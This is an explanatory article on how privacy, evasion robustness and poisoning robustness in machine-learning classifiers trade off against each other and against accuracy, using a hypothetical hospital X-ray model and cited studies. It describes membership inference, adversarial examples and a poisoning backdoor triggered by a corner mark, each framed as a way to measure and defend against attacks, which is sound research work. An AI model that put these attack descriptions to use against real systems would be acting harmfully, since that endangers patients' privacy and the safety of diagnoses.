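# Trade-offs among privacy, evasion robustness and poisoning robustness in machine learning systems

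## The three properties and how each is measured

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data, which exposes them to attacks that ordinary software does not face. Privacy means that a trained model does not reveal the records it learned from. Evasion robustness means that the model still answers correctly when someone tampers with its input, and poisoning robustness means that it does so when someone has tampered with its training data. Engineers have mostly built defences against one kind of attack at a time. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) points out that deployed models need protection against several risks at once, and that a defence against one risk may change the exposure to another.

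A hypothetical hospital runs a classifier on chest X-rays, trained on 50,000 images from its own cancer patients and from two partner clinics. The classifier gives each new image a probability of showing a tumour, and radiologists read the images with high probabilities first. A system's primary objective is the task it exists to do, together with the measure of success its owner uses. Here, the objective is to flag as many real tumours as possible with a tolerable number of false alarms.

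Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. For example, an insurer with an old X-ray of an applicant could query a classifier trained on cancer patients' X-rays. Suppose the classifier answers with 99.9% confidence, compared with about 90% for similar images from strangers. Models tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so the gap is evidence that the applicant's X-ray was in the training set, and therefore that the applicant was probably a cancer patient. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives the similar case of a study of people with a rare disease, where membership alone discloses the diagnosis.

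Someone with access to the software that carries images to the classifier could mount an evasion attack instead. They could change an image's pixel values too slightly for a radiologist to notice, yet lower the tumour score from 0.97 to 0.04. The altered image is an adversarial example. A poisoning attack starts earlier, when a technician at a partner clinic contributes a few hundred training X-rays that show tumours but are labelled "healthy" and have a small mark in one corner. The classifier learns to associate the mark with "healthy" and classifies any later X-ray that carries it as healthy. This kind of poisoning is a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger.

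A threat model states what an attacker wants, can change and knows, and these attackers differ in all three. The insurer only needs to query the model. The technician must control some training data and, to trigger the backdoor, some later inputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and training data, a black-box attacker sees little more than the model's answers, and real attackers often fall somewhere in between. Testers study white-box attackers mainly because a defence that stops them should also stop weaker attackers.

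### Privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of the training procedure, which has to involve randomness. Let $M$ be the procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them has an extra record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

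When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, anyone examining the finished model can learn little about whether the training data included the extra record. The parameter $\delta$ allows for rare failures. Publishing one randomly chosen record out of $n$ in full satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/n$, so practitioners set $\delta$ well below $1/n$.

A limit on membership inference follows in one step. Suppose $D$ contains the applicant's X-ray and $D'$ does not, and let $S$ be the set of models at which the insurer would conclude "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR), the chance of catching a real member. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR), the chance of accusing a non-member. So

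$$\text{TPR}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

The derivation assumes nothing about the attacker's knowledge or computing power, so the limit holds even for someone who has the model's weights and every other training record. Applying the definition to the opposite verdict, with the two datasets swapped, gives a second limit, $\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR}-\delta)$, which is tighter when $\varepsilon$ is large. With $\delta$ near zero, the tighter of the two limits is as follows.

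| ε | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker who tolerates 1% false positives can identify at most 2.7% of members. At $\varepsilon=8$, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Large values are still common. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US Census release used $\varepsilon=19.61$. They explain that the analysis covers the worst case and is often loose, so requiring a small $\varepsilon$ reduces accuracy even though the real leakage may be well below the limit. They recommend measuring leakage with actual attacks alongside the theoretical analysis.

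Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a new one, and the attacker has to say which it is. Earlier papers mostly reported the share of correct guesses, which can be misleading. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's error on the record is low. On CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes), it was right about 60% of the time. But on the 1% of images with the lowest error, where a guess of "member" should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members, which doesn't help an insurer trying to find out which patients are in the training data. An attack that exposed a few patients with near certainty would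 help the insurer but barely raise the share of correct guesses.

They therefore propose measuring the TPR at a low fixed FPR, such as 0.1%. Their attack, LiRA, trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half with the target record and half without. It fits a bell curve to each group's confidence on that record, then checks which curve better explains the real model's confidence. At a 0.1% FPR, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on the harder CIFAR-100, while the low-error attack identified 0.0% on both.

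Those figures depend a good deal on how the target was trained. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the original CIFAR-10 setup and got a TPR of 10.3% at 0.1% FPR. Stronger measures against overfitting lowered the TPR to 2.7%, and starting from a model pretrained on other images lowered it to 0.5%, while test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. The attack is also less reliable when members are rare. If one person in a hundred is a member, a TPR of 2.7% at 0.1% FPR yields about 27 true positives per 100,000 people and 99 false ones. Jebreel and Sánchez found that about two thirds of positive verdicts were correct at that rarity when the attacker used a much stricter threshold, set without access to the target's training data.

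This is reassuring for the careful hospital, but not a guarantee. A measured attack gives only a lower bound on the leakage, since a better attack may be found later, while DP gives an upper bound. A weak LiRA result also describes the average record, and the patient with the unusual X-ray may be much easier to detect.

The usual way to obtain the ceiling for a neural network is DP-SGD, a change to ordinary gradient training (in which the model's parameters move, step by step, in the direction that reduces error on a batch of records). Each step of DP-SGD goes like this:

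1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for every record in it.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ down to $C$. With $C=1$, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

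After the clipping in step 2, no record can shift the sum by more than $C$, so noise on the scale of $C$ is enough to obscure whether a given record is present. Each training step still leaks a little information, and training takes thousands of steps, so an accounting procedure is used to compute the total leakage as an $\varepsilon$ for the chosen $\delta$. More noise or fewer steps give a smaller $\varepsilon$.

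### Evasion robustness

The threat model for evasion must specify how much the attacker may change the input. Usually, the attacker may add any perturbation $\eta$ to the input $x$ as long as its size $\|\eta\|$ does not exceed a budget $r$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $r$ caps the change to any single pixel. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. (Papers on evasion often write the budget as ε and the perturbation as δ, which are unrelated to the DP parameters.) Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, instead define the attacker's problem as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. A correctly classified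 image is robust at $r$ if this smallest perturbation exceeds $r$.

Testers cannot try every perturbation, so they run an attack and measure how often the model is still correct. This gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Robust accuracy measured only with stock attacks therefore deserves little trust.

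Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up to such testing. It replaces the ordinary training goal with a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the error. The inner maximisation simulates the attacker. Starting from a training image, it takes several small steps in the direction that increases the error, moving the result back inside the budget whenever it falls outside. The outer minimisation then makes a normal training update on the perturbed image with its correct label. With ten inner steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Because the inner search is approximate, there is no proof that the finished model is robust, only that it has been trained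 against strong attacks of a particular kind and size.

Randomised smoothing does give a proof. Given an image, the system makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the majority class. A small perturbation barely shifts the distribution of the noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the winning class has probability $p>1/2$ under noise, the answer provably stays the same for every perturbation with $\ell_2$ size below

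$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The system estimates a safe lower value of $p$ from the votes and abstains when the majority is too thin. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.64. That sounds generous. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 X-ray, though, it allows a change of less than one grey level (out of 256) per pixel. Testers report certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a radius of at least $r$, and this is a lower limit on robust accuracy.

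Both defences address small perturbations, but attackers may use larger ones. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro describe visible patches that make a vision system misread the object they sit on. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector was uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Robust accuracy at a given $r$ does not measure resistance to attacks like these.

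### Poisoning robustness

For poisoning, the budget is the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls. A budget of one per cent of the hospital's training set is 500 images. The threat model should also state whether the attacker chooses the labels. In a clean-label attack, someone else assigns the labels, which makes the attack harder.

The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants the classifier to fail in general, testers measure its accuracy on clean test images after training on the corrupted data. If the attacker plants a backdoor, testers report accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. They need both because a good backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact. The hospital's routine monitoring would probably detect a general decline,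 but it would miss a backdoor triggered by the corner mark.

Cavallaro and De Cristofaro formulate the attacker's problem as a nested optimisation. The attacker chooses the poisoned records that will do the most damage to the model trained on clean and poisoned records together. In principle, testing each candidate set of poisoned records requires a new training run, so testers use approximate attacks. As with evasion, a defence that looks strong in these tests may fail against a better attack.

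Filtering defences try to remove poisoned records before training. One early method adds a record and discards it if the model's accuracy drops; others look for outliers, or for unusual clusters in the model's internal representation of the data. All of them rely on poisoned records looking different from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data than when the poison is sparse and stealthy. They also cite a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data, such as the small marks that scanners often leave in the corner of X-rays.

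Some poison will get through, so the other family of defenses limits how much any record can change the model. Training with a trimmed loss leaves out the records with the largest errors. In federated learning, where participants send model updates instead of data, robust aggregation similarly limits the influence of any one update. DP also belongs to this family because, by definition, it bounds the effect of a single record.

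Partitioning is the clearest example of how such a limit becomes a certificate. The hospital splits its data into 50 separate parts, trains one model on each and lets them vote. An extra poisoned image lands in one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 38 models vote "tumour" and 12 vote "healthy", twelve poisoned images can at most narrow the count to 26 against 24, so the verdict provably stays "tumour". The drawback is that each model learns from only 1,000 images.

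### Comparing designs

Suppose the hospital has built and tested five versions of its classifier. The figures are invented, and the letters do not represent particular defences.

| Design | Tumours found (clean images) | Members caught at 0.1% FPR | Accuracy under small perturbations | Backdoor success with 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 8% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 88% | 0.3% | 15% | 40% |
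| C | 86% | 9% | 55% | 85% |
| D | 85% | 2% | 50% | 35% |
| E | 84% | 3% | 45% | 60% |

Design E is worse than D in every column, so the hospital can drop it whatever its priorities. A, B, C and D form the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot improve on one property without losing on another. Moving from A to B detects fewer tumours but greatly improves privacy, and moving from B to D loses some of that privacy but improves resistance to evasion. To choose among the four, the hospital must judge which properties matter more, and further testing cannot settle that. Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may not be possible to maximise all the desirable properties at once. They recommend testing new defences on all of them together and using the Pareto front to compare the results.

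The first column is needed because a classifier can be private and robust but useless. A classifier that labels every image "healthy" does not depend on its training data, so it has $\varepsilon=0$, and neither a perturbation nor a poisoned record can change its output. If 95% of the scans are healthy, its accuracy under attack is 95%, even though it detects no tumours.

The front also depends on the threat model. If the evasion attacker used a visible patch instead of faint pixel changes, accuracy under attack might become 5% for A, 8% for B, 20% for C, 18% for D and 40% for E. Design E, which the hospital had just rejected, would then be the most robust to evasion and would join the front, even though the model itself had not changed.

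Maximising all three properties is not a well-defined goal until we specify the attacker and the unit of protection. Each property has a different value for each attacker, and a powerful enough attacker defeats any useful design. For example, an attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget can replace the X-ray with another patient's. The unit of protection matters for privacy. If the hospital trains with $\varepsilon=1$ per image and a patient contributed ten images, the guarantee for that patient is only $\varepsilon=10$, and the factor in the bound rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

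## What each protection costs the system's main task

In the invented comparison of five classifiers, the design with the highest accuracy was also the easiest to attack. Real systems often show the same pattern, because a protection stops the classifier from using some information, either faint patterns in an image or details of individual records. If that information would have helped on ordinary inputs, accuracy falls. A hospital that can accept missing five more tumours in every hundred has to divide that allowance among all the protections it wants. Two defences can therefore compete for the allowance even if neither affects the attack the other was built to stop.

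### Evasion: one strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which the cost of evasion robustness is provable. Each input has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

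With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature gives it only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 lies three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

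An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' mean from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$, so that they look exactly as they would under the opposite label. This reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses only their average to 0.1%. The same change barely affects the strong feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$.

A cleverer classifier has the same problem. The strong feature is wrong on 50 of 1,000 clean inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 errors, so it must get at least 40 of those 50 right by following the weak features over the strong one. The attacker then reverses the weak features in the other 950 inputs. These now look just like the clean inputs with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, and is now wrong. It gets at most 190 of the 950 right, which is 19% of all 1,000 inputs. The attacker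 can make every feature point to the wrong label in the remaining 50, and these cannot raise the total above 19%. In general, a classifier with ordinary error rate $e$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$, which is $19e$ here.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The last row shows the classifier that uses only the strong feature. More training data would not change any of these limits, but they hold only if the strong feature is fallible, the weak features of the two classes overlap, and the attacker can change every feature by at least $2\eta$ at once. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their construction assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and robust.

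Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't satisfy these conditions. They measured the distance between the closest training images from different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, any two training images from different classes differed by at least 0.212 in some pixel, while the usual attack budget is 0.031. In all four datasets, the separation was at least three times the budget after they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. They then proved that if the classes lie more than $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right, even when an attack perturbs the image by $r$, because the perturbed image is still closer to its own class than to any other.

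That proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find one. "Nearest class" here means the class with the nearest image among all those that could ever belong to it, and nobody has all those images. The measurements also come from curated benchmarks, which Yang and colleagues warn can give a false sense of security. An early tumour on an X-ray may be a faint shadow that a small perturbation could erase, in which case the hospital's classes would not be separated.

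Their experiments suggest that current training methods cause much of the accuracy loss on benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 93.8% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training reached 83.5% on clean images and 43.5% under attack. The adversarially trained network still scored about 93% under attack on its own training images, so its resistance to perturbations generalized poorly to new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the accuracy of one related method from 84.5% to 84.7% on clean images and from 48.6% to 52.3% under attack.

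### How far robust image models have come

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same strong attacks on every submitted model, shows how much of the gap later work has closed. In late 2020, its best CIFAR-10 model had 91.1% clean accuracy and 65.9% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% and 75.3% for the leader, though the newest CIFAR-10 entry it includes dates from 2024. It compares all 186 robust models on four RobustBench tracks with ordinary models. The table gives the three tracks that limit how much an attacker can change each pixel (8/255 for the first two and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs).

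| Dataset | Best ordinary model, clean | Ten most robust models, mean clean | All robust models, mean under attack | Mean clean loss against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 74.9% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 77.9% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairest estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness itself, since the best ordinary models often use better architectures. It is still rough, because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture for about half the models. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points. The leading CIFAR-10 model is a very large WideResNet, and ordinary networks of that family score about 95 to 96%, so it may lose only about two points of accuracy on clean images. It also misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack,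 even though the attack makes changes that people barely notice.

Extra training data recovers a good deal of the lost accuracy. In the 2020 leaderboard, two models shared the same large WideResNet architecture, and the one trained with additional data scored 5.8 points higher on clean images and 8.7 points higher under attack. Replacing a smaller network with the large one, both with extra data, added 1.6 points on clean images and 3.1 under attack. However, more data also helps ordinary models. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), but reduced it on the full datasets.

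Some methods improve robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a change to a trained network that blocks small variations in its internal features. In one large CIFAR-10 model, this raised accuracy under a standard attack from 76.4% to 78.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%. The current leader uses this method, but its robust score is lower, at 75.3%, because RobustBench uses stronger attacks. Another approach combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The best such hybrid in Bunzel's comparison has about 95.2% clean accuracy, the highest of any robust model on its track.

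### Privacy: the noise

In a model with $d$ parameters, DP-SGD's noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$ in each of $d$ coordinates, and so a total length of about $\sigma C\sqrt d$. Dividing by the batch size $B$ leaves noise of length $\sigma C\sqrt d/B$, while the average clipped gradient is never longer than $C$. To train for $T$ steps on $n$ records, the usual accounting requires $\sigma$ to be roughly $\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, up to a constant. Substituting this gives

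$$\frac{\text{length of the noise}}{C}\;\approx\;\frac{\sqrt{d\,T\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the hospital trains a network with a million parameters on its 50,000 images for 1,000 steps, with $\delta$ at one in a million. The noise in each step is about 2.3 times as long as the longest possible gradient at $\varepsilon=1$, and 0.3 times as long at $\varepsilon=8$. Training on ten times as many patients would reduce the noise as much as raising $\varepsilon$ tenfold, without weakening the privacy guarantee. Using a network with 100 times as many parameters would make the noise ten times as long.

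Training can still work when the noise is larger than the gradient, because the noise is independent across steps and partly cancels, while a useful gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction. Noise in directions that hardly affect the predictions also does little harm, so the $\sqrt d$ can overstate the penalty for large models. Extra computation helps by allowing larger batches, which give a more representative gradient. With the number of steps fixed, they do this without adding noise, because $B$ cancels out of the formula.

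The hospital could also start from a network already trained on public images and train only the last layer on its own data. That layer might have 4,000 parameters instead of a million, which would make the noise vector about 16 times shorter. This works well if the features learned from public images already distinguish the hospital's cases, but they may not for an unusual tumour.

### Privacy: the rare cases

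Even a perfect private training method would lose some accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. In many datasets, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so even a large training set contains many that appear only once. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model predicts it correctly when trained on the record but would probably get it wrong otherwise.

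Suppose the hospital has a single image of some odd-looking tumour. It may represent a type that affects one patient in 50,000, in which case memorising its label will help with future patients. It may also be a freak or a labelling error, and memorising it would be useless. One example doesn't reveal which it is. An algorithm that skips all such records will miss the useful ones, so the most accurate algorithm has to memorise the useless ones as well. In the simplest version of his model, where labels are correct, Feldman proves that

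$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of singletons misclassified}),$$

where a singleton is a training record that is alone in its subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

He gives an example with 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on). About 17% of the records are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is around 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

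DP limits memorisation directly. If a singleton's label could be any of ten with equal probability, a private model labels that record correctly with probability at most $0.1e^{\varepsilon}+\delta$. Combining this limit with Feldman's figures and setting $\delta$ to zero gives a lower bound on the accuracy that any private algorithm loses in his example.

| ε | Singletons classified correctly, at most | Unavoidable extra error |
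|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 27% | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 74% | 2.1 points |
| 3 or more | 100% | none |

The theorem therefore doesn't explain the losses at $\varepsilon=8$, which must come from clipping, noise and imperfect training methods. With two equally likely labels, the unavoidable loss disappears at $\varepsilon=0.69$. That threshold may be misleading for the hospital, whose two labels are not equally likely. Suppose a classifier trained without the odd tumour would detect it 5% of the time. By the definition of DP, including the image can raise this to at most 14% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 95% at $\varepsilon=3$.

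Feldman's proof assumes that the label of a rare subpopulation cannot be predicted from the rest of the data, which may not hold for real images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested whether memorisation improves accuracy in practice. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard datasets and, for each image, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. For 1,298 test images, a single memorised training image made a significant difference to accuracy, and most of these matched pairs looked alike. These results suggest that memorisation does improve accuracy, though its effect on average accuracy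 is fairly modest.

On MNIST, where images vary little, memorisation mattered much less. Early results for private training fit this pattern. In 2017 work that Feldman cites, privacy reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. He expected better techniques to close some, but not all, of that gap. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on language also support the theory, but cautions that related proofs may not carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, a possible benefit that Feldman's theoretical model leaves out.

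### Poisoning: filters and votes

Filters against poisoning face the same ambiguity. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled records and useful examples of rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable during training. Suppose the hospital leaves out the 1,000 images (2% of its data) with the largest errors. If 500 of them are poisoned, the filter has worked, but it has also discarded 500 genuine images. Losing that 1% of the data should hardly change overall accuracy, but if it includes most of the 40 images of a rare tumour, the classifier may never learn to detect it.

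Limiting each record's influence can also increase error. Feldman considers training methods that ensure changing one record shifts the probability of any prediction by at most $\gamma$. This limit helps against poisoning, but it also caps memorisation at $\gamma$, so his lower bound on the error applies to this defence too.

In the voting scheme with 50 models, three training images of a rare tumour reach at most three of the models. The other 47 are trained without any examples of that type, and if they all classify it as healthy, the vote is at least 47 to 3 against the correct answer. The scheme protects the hospital from three poisoned images in the same way, by outvoting the few models trained on them.

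Certifying a system against more poisoned images requires many more models. To withstand 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set, the winning label must lead by more than 1,000 votes, since each poisoned image can narrow the lead by two. The hospital would need at least 1,001 models, each trained on fewer than 50 images. If 5% of images show tumours, a typical model would have two or three tumour images in its training data. The hospital would also have to run all 1,001 models on every new X-ray.

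More data does not fix this if the attacker controls a fixed fraction of it. If a fraction $f$ of the data is poisoned, each model can learn from fewer than $1/(2f)$ images, however large the dataset is. The limit is 50 images when 1% is poisoned and 500 when 0.1% is. Extra data helps if the attacker can add only a fixed number of images. Starting from a pretrained network helps in both cases because each model then needs fewer examples, provided nobody has poisoned the pretraining data.

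### Who bears the loss

All three protections tend to reduce performance most on small groups and rare classes. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, attributes much of this effect in DP-SGD to gradient clipping. Records from under-represented or difficult groups have larger errors and therefore larger gradients. In ordinary training, an unusual image with a gradient of length 12 has 30 times the influence of a common one with a gradient of length 0.4. After clipping at $C=1$, it has only 2.5 times the influence, so the model learns more slowly from the cases it handles worst.

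Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, add that models rely more on memorisation for small groups, and private training suppresses memorisation. Feldman quantifies this for two groups, each made up of 5,000 subpopulations. One group has 50,000 records and the other has 10,000. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.8, privacy lowers accuracy by at least 1.5 points for the larger group and at least 3.5 for the smaller one. He suggests giving groups different values of $\varepsilon$ to even out these losses, if the benefit justifies the extra privacy risk for the smaller group.

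Robust training can have a much harsher effect. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) reports experiments on synthetic data with two classes, where an ordinary classifier had 100% accuracy on clean inputs from both. With classes of equal size, training against a large perturbation budget reduced this to about 85% for each. When one class was ten times as common as the other, the robust classifier's accuracy was 100% on the common class and 5% on the rare one. With half that budget, accuracy on the rare class was 72%. Results on real images are rarely this extreme, but Cresswell notes that adversarial training widens the gaps between classes there too.

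Overall accuracy can hide these losses. If 1% of the hospital's tumours are of a rare type, and a protection reduces detection of that type from 80% to 20%, overall tumour detection falls by only 0.6 points. Yang and colleagues suggest accuracy on each class as a stricter goal, but this would also miss the loss, because the rare type belongs to the broader class "tumour". The hospital would have to measure detection of the rare type separately, and a test set with 500 tumours would contain only about five examples of it.

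## How training against adversarial examples can expose training data

Yang and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that an adversarially trained network can resist perturbations of its training images far better than perturbations of new ones. This gap is also a privacy problem, because anyone who sees that the network performs unusually well on an image can infer that the image was probably in the training set.

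### Fitting a region instead of a point

Ordinary training pushes the hospital's classifier towards the right answer at 50,000 points, one for each X-ray. Adversarial training pushes it towards the right answer everywhere within the budget $r$ of each point. This can expose the training data as follows:

1. Over many passes, training on perturbed copies of an X-ray works like adding a large number of extra training images around the original.
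2. One patient's X-ray therefore shapes the classifier's answers over a whole region. If the hospital had left that X-ray out, the answers there might be quite different.
3. The procedure can only do this for images it has. A new patient's X-ray gets whatever robustness happens to carry over, so the classifier is more accurate and more confident around training images than around new ones.
4. The wider that gap, the more often the insurer is right to guess "member" when the classifier is confident about the applicant's X-ray.

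The argument depends on the classifier being less robust on new images than on its training images, because the insurer exploits that difference.

### Six defences under attack

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested whether this happens in practice by running membership inference against models trained with six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training, and three were verifiable defences, which calculate an upper bound on the error that any perturbation within the budget could cause and train the model to lower that bound. The datasets were Yale Face (1,900 training images of 38 people under varied lighting), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small training images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

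Song and colleagues' basic attack guesses that an example is a "member" of the training set when the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. Members and non-members were equally likely, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose the threshold that worked best, so the results estimate how well a well-informed attacker would do.

They also designed an attack specifically for robust models. It first perturbs the image to lower the model's confidence as far as the budget allows, then applies the threshold. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a tumour score of 0.97 to a training image and 0.95 to a similar new image. These scores are hard to tell apart, but after perturbation they might be 0.93 and 0.40.

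The table compares ordinary training with the standard form of adversarial training.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under evasion attack, training images | Accuracy under evasion attack, test images | Correct membership guesses, original image | Correct membership guesses, perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | Ordinary | 4.5% | 2.9% | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Yale Face | Adversarial | 99.0% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
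| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 4.4% | 4.1% | 57.1% | 51.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 96.9% | 68.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 96.1% | 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |

Song and colleagues summarise these results as the attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With whichever attack worked better on each model, adversarial training raised the advantage from 11.7% to 37.7% on Yale Face, from 14.2% to 29.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 14.9% to 51.3% on CIFAR-10. It also roughly doubled the advantage on smartphone motion data, so the effect is not limited to images.

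Perturbing the image helps the attacker only when the model is robust. An ordinary network misclassifies nearly every perturbed image, whether or not it trained on the original, so the perturbation destroys the difference the attacker looks for. The perturbed-image attack also needs more access, since Song and colleagues used the model's gradients to build the perturbations. An insurer who can only submit images and read the scores would do about as well as the attack in the column for original images, so limiting access this way hardly protects the training data on CIFAR-10.

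Further experiments support the explanation in terms of regions. Song and colleagues removed 60 CIFAR-10 images, ten at a time, and retrained. Confidence on the removed images changed more for the robust model than for the ordinary one. In another experiment, the basic attack was right 57% of the time when no training images were adversarially perturbed, 67% with half, 71% with three quarters and 75% with all. Raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255 increased the attack's accuracy from 64% to 75%.

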